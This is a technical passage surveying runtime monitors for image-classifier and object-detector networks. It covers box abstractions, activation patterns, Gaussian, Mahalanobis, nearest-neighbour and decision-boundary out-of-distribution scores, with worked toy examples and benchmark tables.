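1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector $h$ of each one at the chosen layer. Keep only the images that the network classifies correctly, and sort their vectors by class.
2. Split each class's vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around $k$ centres. Start with one cluster and add more until another one would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a fraction $\tau$.
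3. For each cluster $C$, store the smallest and largest value of every feature:

$$m_i = \min_{h \in C} h_i, \qquad M_i = \max_{h \in C} h_i$$

During operation, the network predicts a class and the monitor looks up the boxes for that class. It accepts the output if at least one of them contains $h$ and rejects it otherwise. For example, if the network predicts "dog" for an image whose features lie only in a "cat" box, the monitor rejects the prediction.

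Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give a toy network with two hidden neurons, so its feature space is a plane. The network predicts class 1 for six training inputs:

| Training input | Feature vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.08, 0.06) | Correct |
| B | (0.18, 0.16) | Correct |
| C | (0.70, 0.60) | Correct |
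| D | (0.80, 0.70) | Correct |
| E | (0.29, 0.28) | Wrong |
| F | (0.39, 0.38) | Wrong |

The box monitor leaves out E and F. With two clusters, A and B give the box $[0.08, 0.18] \times [0.06, 0.16]$, and C and D give $[0.70, 0.80] \times [0.60, 0.70]$. Suppose the network predicts class 1 for two new inputs. The monitor accepts the one with features (0.14, 0.13), which lie in the lower box, and rejects the one with features (0.58, 0.56), which lie in neither. A single box around A, B, C and D would accept both new inputs and also contain the errors E and F. The two small boxes together cover about 4% of the single box's area.

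For $d$ features, storing a box takes $2d$ numbers and checking it takes at most $2d$ comparisons, regardless of the number of training images. Henzinger and colleagues timed their monitor on a laptop with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It checked 10,000 images at four layers in about 2 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per image. Clustering took 159 seconds, but the designer does this only once.

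### What the first box experiments found

Henzinger and colleagues created novel inputs by training small convolutional networks on some of a dataset's classes and testing them on all of them. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They show the rates of missed detections and false alarms only in charts and don't give the number of boxes, so the results are useful mainly for showing the direction of the effects.

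When the network had been trained on only a few classes, the boxes detected novel classes better than confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 did. But they needed plenty of training data. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge every box by 10% and raise $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.3, which gives fewer clusters. On MNIST with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images.

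They also prove that if no further input from a known class could enlarge the boxes, every rejection is correct, because the rejected input can't belong to the predicted class. No finite sample can confirm that this condition holds. The guarantee doesn't cover missed detections, since a misclassified input can have features inside a box.

The same procedure works with other enclosures. A ball has one radius for all features, and Henzinger and colleagues found it too coarse because neurons vary over different ranges. An octagon is a box with extra limits on the sum and difference of each pair of features. In the toy example, the difference $h_1 - h_2$ runs from 0.02 to 0.10 for A to D, but is 0.01 for both E and F. One octagon around A to D therefore rejects both errors, which one box can't do. It also rejects the new input at (0.14, 0.13), which lies between A and B but also has a difference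 of 0.01.

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and so does the computation an octagon requires. On MNIST, octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes at four layers took 2 seconds, detected more and raised fewer false alarms. The extra layers gave the boxes an advantage, so the result shows that the boxes made better use of computing time, but not which shape is better at a given layer.

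A confidence threshold is also a box, but over the softmax outputs instead of the hidden features. It limits the predicted class's probability to between $t$ and 1 and leaves the other outputs unrestricted. Henzinger and colleagues applied a confidence threshold to the inputs that their boxes accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better. In Franc and colleagues' later ImageNet results, a second score helped a great deal, which suggests that this finding may not extend to larger networks.

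### Activation patterns

A year before the box monitor, *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) described a monitor that stores much less about each training image. It records only whether each ReLU neuron in a layer has a positive value. An image's activation pattern is then a string of ones and zeros, such as 001 when only the last of three neurons is on.

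For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. It accepts a new input if the input's pattern differs in at most $\gamma$ positions (a Hamming distance of at most $\gamma$) from a stored pattern for the predicted class. With 40 neurons, one stored pattern covers 41 patterns at $\gamma = 1$ and 821 at $\gamma = 2$.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron at a time and stores parts that patterns share only once. To increase $\gamma$ by one, they replace each position in turn with "–", which matches either 0 or 1, so 001 becomes –01, 0–1 and 00–. A lookup takes at most one test per neuron, however large $\gamma$ is.

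The diagram can become very large, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For bigger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on an 8 GB limit while building one for a layer of only 84 neurons.

Before the ReLU, each pattern corresponds to an orthant, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The accepted region is a union of orthants, each extending to infinity. Doubling every value leaves the pattern unchanged, so this monitor, like a confidence threshold, can't detect that a vector is unusually far from the origin.

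On MNIST, Cheng and colleagues monitored a 40-neuron layer of a convolutional network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. Their published percentages imply the following shares of all images:

| $\gamma$ | False alarms | Correct rejections | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.84% | 0.82% | 0.37% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.44% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.41% | 0.19% | 1.00% |

They point out that at $\gamma = 2$ the monitor accepts 99.4% of images and that almost a third of its rejections are correct. But it catches only 16% of the network's errors, compared with 69% at $\gamma = 0$.

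For GTSRB, they monitored only stop signs and used 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer. The percentages match counts out of 240 images. If those are the counts, the monitor rejected 79 images at $\gamma = 0$, of which 8 were errors, and 11 images at $\gamma = 3$, of which 6 were errors. False alarms therefore fell from 71 to 5, but the monitor missed at least two errors at $\gamma = 3$. The trade-off is attractive, but it is based on very few images.

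### Boxes around wrong outputs

Discarding E and F throws away the only examples of what the network gets wrong. Wu and colleagues build separate boxes for them. In the toy example, the error box is $[0.29, 0.39] \times [0.28, 0.38]$. Their monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- "accept" if the vector lies in a box for correct outputs and in no error box
- "uncertain" if it lies in both kinds of box
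- "reject" if it lies in no box for correct outputs

In the toy example, the error box has no effect when A to D have two boxes, because it overlaps neither. If A to D share one large box, the error box lies entirely inside it, and the monitor labels any new vector there "uncertain". A system that can only use an output or fall back must choose between them when the verdict is "uncertain". If it falls back, the accepted region is a union of boxes with rectangular pieces cut out.

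Frequent overlaps mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate right and wrong outputs at that layer. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues measure how coarse the boxes are. They divide the single large box into a grid with as many intervals per feature as there are vectors. This grid gives "resolution boxes" their name. The clustering coverage is the share of grid cells that the smaller boxes touch. For A to D, the grid has 16 cells and the two boxes touch 2 of them, so the coverage is 0.125.

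Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors, one for every combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$, on 10,000 MNIST images and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. They again report the results in charts, without box counts. False alarms were rare, but missed detections were common, and in most cases the boxes stayed too coarse until $\tau$ fell below about 0.1. Small values of $\tau$ also removed most of the "uncertain" verdicts. They warn that this can happen because the clusters have shrunk to single vectors, which makes the boxes pointless.

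Error boxes are also built from few examples. The network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors, or 14 per digit on average. A more accurate network gives the monitor even fewer errors to learn from.

### Thousands of boxes for an object detector

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies boxes to Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes up to 1,000 regions per image and then classifies each one. The monitor reads 1,024 features for each region and checks them against the boxes of the predicted class.

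The BAM paper argues that the features of a class need not form a single convex cluster. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The features of pedestrians, for example, may form several separate groups, and any convex region around all of them includes the space between. A union of convex polytopes (convex regions with flat sides) can leave that space out. BAM uses only boxes, which lack the slanted sides of an octagon.

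The designer chooses a target number of vectors per cluster, $\rho$, instead of tuning $\tau$. A class with $m$ vectors gets $m/\rho$ boxes, rounded down, and one class got as many as 8,000. BAM then enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of ID objects.

The baseline was VOS, which retrains the detector with artificial outliers and models each class as one Gaussian cluster. Each detector was trained on one driving dataset, either BDD100K or KITTI. The OOD objects came from three general photograph collections, MS-COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC. The table shows missed detections as the percentage of OOD objects accepted, averaged over the three collections. Both monitors reject 5% of ID objects.

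| Training data | Detector backbone | VOS | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 48.1 | 38.9 |
| BDD100K | ResNet-101 | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| BDD100K | RegNetX-4.0GF | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| KITTI | ResNet-50 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| KITTI | ResNet-101 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| KITTI | RegNetX-4.0GF | 11.0 | 7.5 |

BAM had fewer missed detections in 16 of the 18 comparisons, without any change to the detector. This is good evidence for the method but only indirect evidence for the argument about convexity, because VOS differs from BAM in its training as well as in the shape of its boundary, and Wu and colleagues don't compare many boxes per class with one. When they varied $\rho$ from 100 to 300, which changes the number of boxes threefold, the results hardly changed.

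The number of boxes affects the running time. On KITTI, the monitor added 0.3 milliseconds to a running time of 40.8 milliseconds. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes for cars alone, it raised the time for an image with 1,000 proposed regions from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, or by about 11%. Those 7,000 boxes hold 14 million limits, which take up about 57 MB at four bytes per limit.

### Gaussian intervals inside each cluster

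One extreme training vector can stretch a box a long way. An earlier alternative, the Gaussian monitor, avoids this by fitting a normal distribution to each neuron's values and accepting only the central interval that holds about 95% of them. A typical input will fall outside a few intervals by chance. With 64 independent neurons, only about 4% of ordinary inputs would lie inside all 64 intervals. The monitor therefore counts how many neurons have values inside their intervals and accepts the output if the count is high enough.

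The Gaussian monitor has only one set of intervals per class, so it covers the gaps between clusters. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) first clusters the vectors, as the box monitor does, and then fits Gaussian intervals to each cluster.

They tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with three clusters per class, giving 30 boxes for CIFAR-10 and 129 for GTSRB. They set the thresholds of all monitors to reject 10% of the correct outputs on ordinary images. The table gives the percentage of wrong outputs that each monitor accepted. "Original settings" means the Gaussian monitor as first published, which reads an earlier layer.

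| Wrong outputs on | Gaussian, no clusters | Gaussian, original settings | Gaussian, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.8 | 89.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered lighting | 90.9 | 84.2 | 75.4 |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| GTSRB test images | 78.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 |
| GTSRB with altered lighting | 53.7 | 49.3 | 34.5 |
| Chinese traffic signs | 63.6 | 50.9 | 37.2 |

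Clustering helped in every row, but the Gaussian monitor without clusters performed very poorly on CIFAR-10. On the ordinary test images, it did worse than a monitor that rejected 10% of outputs at random, which would miss 90% of errors. Hashemi and colleagues left the plain box monitor out of their comparison because earlier work had found the Gaussian monitor at least as good.

The number of clusters mattered less than the point at which the monitor reads the neurons. The figures for three clusters come from values recorded just before the last hidden layer's ReLU. With values recorded just after it, the best version missed 98.4% of the errors on CIFAR-10 test images instead of 78.3%. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a monitor that reads its output cannot use how negative they were.

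### Turning a box into a graded score

A box monitor gives the same verdict for a vector just outside a box and one far away. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the verdict with a distance. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a bounding box of half-width $r_i$ in feature $i$, the distance is

$$d(h) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - h_i|}{r_i}$$

The monitor takes the smallest distance to any cluster of the predicted class. A threshold of 1 gives a box around the centre, and a higher threshold enlarges all its sides in proportion. In the toy example, the vector (0.58, 0.56) has a distance of 3.4 from the cluster of C and D.

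Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, propose two other scores. The exceedance count is the number of features outside their limits, and the exceedance distance is the sum of the amounts by which they overstep them. Both use the box that gives the lowest value:

$$s_{\text{count}}(h) = \min_C \sum_i \mathbb{1}\!\left(h_i \notin [m_i, M_i]\right)$$

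$$s_{\text{dist}}(h) = \min_C \sum_i \max(m_i - h_i,\; h_i - M_i,\; 0)$$

The vector (0.58, 0.56) is 0.12 below the box of C and D in one feature and 0.04 below it in the other, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.16. BAM uses the same distance to decide how far to enlarge its boxes.

At a threshold of zero, both scores give the original boxes. A higher threshold on the distance moves each side of the box outwards and cuts off the corners diagonally. A threshold of 1 on the count accepts a vector even if one feature is arbitrarily far out of range, so the accepted region, unlike a box, is unbounded. In two dimensions, it is a cross with infinitely long arms. The Gaussian monitor's vote produces the same kind of region.

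Yahiaoui and colleagues also offer a version of each score that doesn't rely on a single predicted class. It computes the score $s(x,k)$ against the boxes of every class $k$ and averages the results using the softmax probabilities $p_k$:

$$s_{\text{agg}}(x) = \sum_k p_k\, s(x,k)$$

Suppose an image has a count of 2 against the "cat" boxes and 10 against the "dog" boxes. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.02, the average weighted by these probabilities is 2.16. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it rises to 5.2. The averaged score therefore depends partly on the network's confidence.

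### Which variables the boxes limit

In a convolutional layer, each channel applies the same filter at every position in the image. A box bounding all of these values would have a very large number of sides, and shifting an object slightly would change many of the values. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead summarise each channel by three numbers: its smallest value, its largest value, and the fraction of positions at which it is positive. They also include the feature vector from the last hidden layer, and rescale the minima, the maxima and this vector to length 1.

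The rescaling makes the boxes sensitive mainly to a vector's direction, so they give no protection when every feature in the last hidden layer doubles and the confidence rises with it.

The designer clusters the training images by their fractions of positive positions and then fits the boxes to all the summaries. Separating the two steps avoids clustering in a very high-dimensional space. Grouping images with similar activation patterns also limits the number of convex pieces that each box corresponds to in input space. Among inputs that share an activation pattern, a fully connected ReLU network computes each feature as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so a box on the unscaled features corresponds to a convex region with flat sides. If $n$ of the box's intervals extend across zero, the region can break into as many as $2^n$ such pieces, one for each combination of neurons that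 are on or off.

The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in the class, rounded down. This gives up to 70 boxes per class for CIFAR-10, 22 for CIFAR-100 and about 35 for ImageNet.

Monitoring the last two convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer improved detection of far OOD images but worsened detection of near ones. For CIFAR-100, the chance that the monitor ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ID one rose from 83.5% to 88.0% for far images and fell from 79.6% to 77.5% for near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near images share textures and other local detail with the training data, so extra limits on it add noise.

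### Benchmark results against distance-based scores

Yahiaoui and colleagues used OpenOOD's pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. They compared the boxes with the Mahalanobis distance, a stronger variant of it, and the distance to the nearest training vectors. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from a class mean relative to the spread of the features. The table gives the same ranking probability in percent, so 50 is chance and higher is better. "Averaged count" is the count averaged over classes.

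| ID data | OOD sets | Count | Averaged count | Mahalanobis | Stronger Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 94.5 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 88.0 | 88.7 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 91.5 | 94.8 | 74.7 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 91.8 | 95.1 | 74.3 | 86.4 | 90.2 | 85.2 |
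| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.7 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 77.5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 79.9 | 83.6 | 61.9 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 75.5 | 78.6 | 55.4 | 77.0 | 71.1 | 76.0 |

On far OOD images, the boxes beat all three distance scores on three of the four datasets even without averaging. On near OOD images, the plain count does worse than confidence on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Averaging closes most of that gap, but it uses the network's own probabilities, which the distance scores don't. The comparison therefore supports combining boxes with confidence more than using boxes alone. The exceedance distance gives similar results throughout.

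Yahiaoui and colleagues also report an error rate at a fixed threshold. They don't spell out its definition, but because they label OOD as the positive class, it appears to be the share of ID images that a monitor rejects when it misses 5% of the OOD images. On the full ImageNet with far images, this rate was 22.4% for the averaged count, 34.1% for nearest neighbours and 40.9% for the stronger Mahalanobis score. With near images, the rates were 66.2%, 70.9% and 65.0%. None of the monitors is usable at that setting, since each would reject about two thirds of ID images. By this measure, the stronger Mahalanobis score was also ahead on near images for CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet.

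The boxes did better on near images when the network was a transformer, which has no convolutional channels to summarise. With the output of the last encoder block as both the clustering and the box variables, the plain count reached 82.0% on ViT-B/16 and 81.3% on Swin-T, compared with 73.5% and 76.8% for confidence and 80.1% and 78.3% for the stronger Mahalanobis score. On far images, the best existing methods stayed slightly ahead of the boxes. As with DINOv3 in the experiments on two thresholds, near OOD images seem to be less of a problem when the network's features are better.

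All these figures measure how well the boxes separate OOD from ID images, not how well they catch the network's errors on ID images. When Hashemi and colleagues tested for this, their boxes missed most of those errors on CIFAR-10.

### The case for a hard enclosure

Speed is the best-supported argument for a hard enclosure, which only tests whether a vector is inside or outside. Each check compares values with stored limits, and the designer can extend a box to include a new training vector without refitting anything else. A nearest-neighbour monitor must store training vectors and search them for every input. The speed advantage shrinks as the number of boxes grows, as it did for the cars in BDD100K.

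An engineer can also inspect a box one coordinate at a time. For the toy input at (0.58, 0.56), the engineer could log that the first feature was 0.12 below the lower limit of the nearest box and the second was 0.04 below. A confidence of 0.83 can't be broken down this way. But with 1,024 features and thousands of boxes, the log is harder to read, and it helps only if someone knows what the neurons respond to. Monitoring fewer neurons makes the log shorter. When Hashemi and colleagues kept only the most influential quarter of the neurons, the share of CIFAR-10 errors that their monitor caught fell only from 21.7% to 19.6%.

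Fitting the boxes requires no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare or dangerous to collect. The designer can also use correct outputs alone to decide how much to enlarge the boxes, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. But measuring how many errors fall inside the boxes does require examples of failure. Cheng and colleagues needed misclassified validation images to choose $\gamma$, and Wu, Falcone and Bensalem needed pictures of clothing to see that their digit boxes were too coarse.

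## Boundaries drawn by distance and density

A box limits each feature separately, so it does not capture how the features vary together. A monitor can instead measure how far a feature vector lies from the training vectors as a whole and reject it if the distance is too large. The shape of the accepted region depends on how the designer defines distance.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $h$ to class $y$ is

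$$D_y(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_y)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_y)}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the mean feature vector of the class, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A deviation counts less in directions where the training features vary a lot.

For example, suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The vectors (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. The second has a larger Mahalanobis distance (4.74 versus 1.58) because the features tend to rise and fall together in the training data. A monitor with a threshold of 3 on the Mahalanobis distance accepts the first vector and rejects the second.

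The vectors with $D_y(h) \le t$ fill an ellipsoid centered at $\mu_y$. The standard detector estimates a mean for each class and one $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and it accepts a vector if the smallest $D_y(h)$ is at most $t$. Its accepted region is therefore a union of ellipsoids, one per class, that differ only in position.

This shape suits features that follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with the same covariance for all classes. The density of a class is then proportional to $e^{-D_y(h)^2/2}$, so setting a maximum distance is the same as setting a minimum density.

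Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, since with 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, suggest fitting joint Gaussians to small groups of neurons and combining the groups' decisions by vote. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it. A large constant turns the ellipsoid into a ball. After rescaling features to variance 1, they found that a constant of 1 worked on all their networks and datasets.

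Another common remedy is to rescale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. This changes the accepted region in the original feature space from ellipsoids to cones that start at the origin and never end. As with the rescaled boxes, the monitor can't detect unusually long vectors.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores training vectors and computes $r_k(h)$, the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest of them. It accepts $h$ if $r_k(h)$ is at most a radius $r$. For $k = 1$, the accepted region is the union of balls of radius $r$ around the stored vectors. For larger $k$, an accepted vector must lie inside at least $k$ of the balls, so one stray training vector cannot create an accepted region by itself.

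In the toy network from the box monitor example, the correctly classified training vectors were (0.08, 0.06), (0.18, 0.16), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.70). With $k = 1$ and a radius of 0.1, the accepted region has two separate pieces, one around the first two vectors and one around the last two. It excludes the two misclassified vectors, whose nearest neighbours are 0.16 and 0.30 away. The pieces join only when the radius reaches 0.34, which is large enough to include both misclassified vectors.

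A single Gaussian fitted to the same four vectors is centred at (0.44, 0.38), in the gap between the pairs. The Mahalanobis distance there is 0, so that point counts as the most typical possible, although the nearest training vector is 0.34 away.

The distance $r_k$ also gives an estimate of density. If $k$ of $N$ stored vectors lie within $r_k$ of $h$, the density at $h$ is roughly

$$\hat{p}(h) = \frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(h)^d}$$

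where $d$ is the number of features and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A maximum $r_k$ is therefore a minimum estimated density, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The method does assume that the stored vectors are dense enough wherever ID inputs fall. It also needs distances to be informative, which is less certain in many dimensions. A few stored vectors can become the nearest neighbours of a great many others, an effect called hubness, and OOD vectors may then appear close to the training data. (Designers often rescale these vectors to length 1 as well, which again produces cones.)

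### Distance from the main subspace

The residual score measures how far $h$ lies from the directions in which the training features mostly vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. With the first $m$ of them as the columns of a matrix $P$, and $\mu$ as the mean of all training features, the score is

$$\rho(h) = \left\| (I - PP^\top)(h - \mu) \right\|$$

Suppose there are two features and the training vectors lie close to the horizontal axis. The residual is then the vertical distance from that axis. A threshold of 0.5 accepts every vector in a horizontal strip, including (100, 0.1), however far that is from the training vectors. In more dimensions, the accepted region is a tube around a flat subspace and extends along it without limit.

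Let $u_i$ be the coordinate of $h - \mu$ along the $i$-th principal direction, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the training features in that direction. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$,

$$D(h)^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \rho(h)^2 = \sum_{i > m} u_i^2$$

The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space and gives the most weight to those with little variance. The residual ignores the directions with the most variance and weights the rest equally. It works if ID features stay close to a flat subspace and OOD features lie farther from it. Kernel PCA applies a nonlinear transformation first, so the subspace can correspond to a curved surface in the original feature space.

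*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) lists resource use for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The times exclude running the network itself. ViM, which combines the residual with the logits, stands in for the residual score.

| Score | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 32 MB | About 0.01 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 105 MB | 0.34 ms |
| ViM | 8 MB | About 0.01 ms |

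The 105 MB hold only 1% of the training images. An index of the full training set takes about 10 GB.

The speeds depend on the implementation. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured 2.83 milliseconds per image for Mahalanobis and 1.95 for nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the reverse of the ranking above. Both times include 0.53 milliseconds for the network itself.

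### How curved the ideal boundary is

A density threshold uses only the ID features, but the best boundary also depends on where the OOD features lie. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio $g$, which the optimal rule for a mixture of inputs adds to the conditional risk. If the ID features are Gaussian with mean $\mu_I$ and covariance $\Sigma_I$, and the OOD features are Gaussian with mean $\mu_O$ and covariance $\Sigma_O$, then

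$$\ln g(h) = \tfrac12 (h-\mu_I)^\top \Sigma_I^{-1}(h-\mu_I) - \tfrac12 (h-\mu_O)^\top \Sigma_O^{-1}(h-\mu_O) + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{|\Sigma_I|}{|\Sigma_O|}$$

Suppose that both covariances equal $\Sigma$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ twice, with opposite signs. These terms cancel and leave

$$\ln g(h) = (\mu_O-\mu_I)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum of the features, so every threshold on $g$ gives a flat boundary (a hyperplane). A linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features, like the one Franc and colleagues trained, can represent this ratio exactly.

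With unequal covariances, the term $\tfrac12 h^\top(\Sigma_I^{-1}-\Sigma_O^{-1})h$ remains and the boundary is quadratic. If the OOD features spread more widely than the in-distribution features in every direction, the accepted region is an ellipsoid. If they spread more in some directions and less in others, the region is unbounded.

The same thing happens with one feature. In each row below, the ID feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the monitor accepts when $g \le 1$.

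| OOD mean | OOD variance | $\ln g(h)$ | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $2h - 2$ | $h \le 1$ |
| 0 | 9 | $0.44h^2 - 1.10$ | $-1.57 \le h \le 1.57$ |
| 2 | 9 | $0.44h^2 + 0.22h - 1.32$ | $-1.99 \le h \le 1.49$ |
| 0 | 1/9 | $1.10 - 4h^2$ | $h \le -0.52$ or $h \ge 0.52$ |

In the second row, the two cut-offs accept 88% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs. A single cut-off that also accepts 88% of ID inputs accepts 65% of OOD inputs.

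But in the first row, a second cut-off makes the monitor miss more OOD inputs. To accept 95% of ID inputs, a one-sided monitor accepts $h \le 1.64$ and misses 36% of OOD inputs. A monitor that limits the distance from the ID mean accepts $-1.96 \le h \le 1.96$ and misses 48%. Half of the ID inputs it rejects have very negative values, where there are almost no OOD inputs. In the last row, OOD inputs cluster around the ID mean, so the best monitor rejects values near the mean, which a monitor that limits the distance from it cannot do.

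A density threshold is ideal when OOD features are about equally likely everywhere, since $g$ then depends only on the ID density. If the ID features are Gaussian and the OOD variance is very large in every direction, the second term of $\ln g$ is nearly constant, and the rest is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Assuming a uniform OOD density is reasonable when the designer knows nothing about the OOD inputs. It is less reasonable for near OOD images, whose features may have a similar spread to the ID features and differ mainly in one direction.

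### Distance to the classifier's own boundaries

The fast decision-boundary detector (fDBD) of Liu and Qin measures distance from the borders between classes. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class. For any other class $y$, they compute

$$B_y(h) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat y}-w_y)\cdot h + b_{\hat y}-b_y\right|}{\|w_{\hat y}-w_y\|}$$

The numerator is the difference between two logits, which the network has already computed. The result is the distance from $h$ to the flat surface where the two logits are equal.

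A shift in $h$ changes the prediction to $y$ only if it raises the logit of $y$ above all the others, not just above that of $\hat y$. The true distance to the region of class $y$ is therefore at least $B_y(h)$, and for the closest boundary the two are equal. In a check against numerical optimization, the relative error was below 1.5%. The optimization took 992 milliseconds per image, while the formula added no measurable time.

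Liu and Qin found that ID features tend to lie further from the boundaries than OOD features, but that both groups move away from the boundaries as they move away from the training mean $\mu$. They therefore divide by the distance from the mean and average over the other $K - 1$ classes:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\neq\hat y}\frac{B_y(h)}{\|h-\mu\|}$$

The monitor accepts high values. With two classes, $B_y(h)$ alone is the logit difference divided by a constant, so a threshold on it gives the same half-spaces as a confidence threshold. Dividing by the distance from $h$ to $\mu$ changes the half-spaces into cones. Suppose the boundary is the vertical axis and $\mu$ is the origin. The vectors (3, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 30) have the same confidence, but their scores are 1, 0.6 and about 0.1. fDBD can thus detect a vector that has moved a long way parallel to the boundary, but not one that has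 moved straight away from it, such as (300, 0), which still scores 1.

The table gives the ranking probability, the same measure as for the boxes, in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. All four OOD sets are usually classed as far OOD: house numbers (SVHN), two sets of scenes (iSUN and Places365) and textures. The times include running the network.

| Score | SVHN | iSUN | Places365 | Textures | Time per image |
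|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 91.3 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 0.53 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 95.7 | 97.9 | 68.4 | 85.9 | 2.83 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.5 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 1.95 ms |
| ViM | 95.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 95.0 | 0.70 ms |
| fDBD | 96.1 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 0.53 ms |

The averages for nearest neighbours, ViM and fDBD are within 0.2 points of each other, even though the scores produce very different boundaries. fDBD's clearer advantage is its speed. Changing how the network learned its features helped much more than changing the boundary. When Liu and Qin switched to a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the average rose from 94.2 to 97.9 for nearest neighbours and to 97.6 for fDBD.

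### Which score wins on which network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested this dependence in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* by comparing 22 scores on 280 convolutional networks (VGG-13) trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs). The ID data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

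The study used three training methods. The first is ordinary training, with an extra output that learns to predict the probability of the true class. In the second, the network can receive hints about the right label but is penalized for low confidence. The third, Deep Gamblers, adds an "abstain" option to the list of classes. The study sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by measuring distances between images with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in one space.

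For each setting, they identified the scores that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the best one. They compared OOD images only with ID images that the network classified correctly, and ranked the network's errors on ID images in a separate test.

| Inputs to reject | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on fine-tuned ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own errors | Confidence and other softmax scores | Confidence and other softmax scores |
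| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA residual |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

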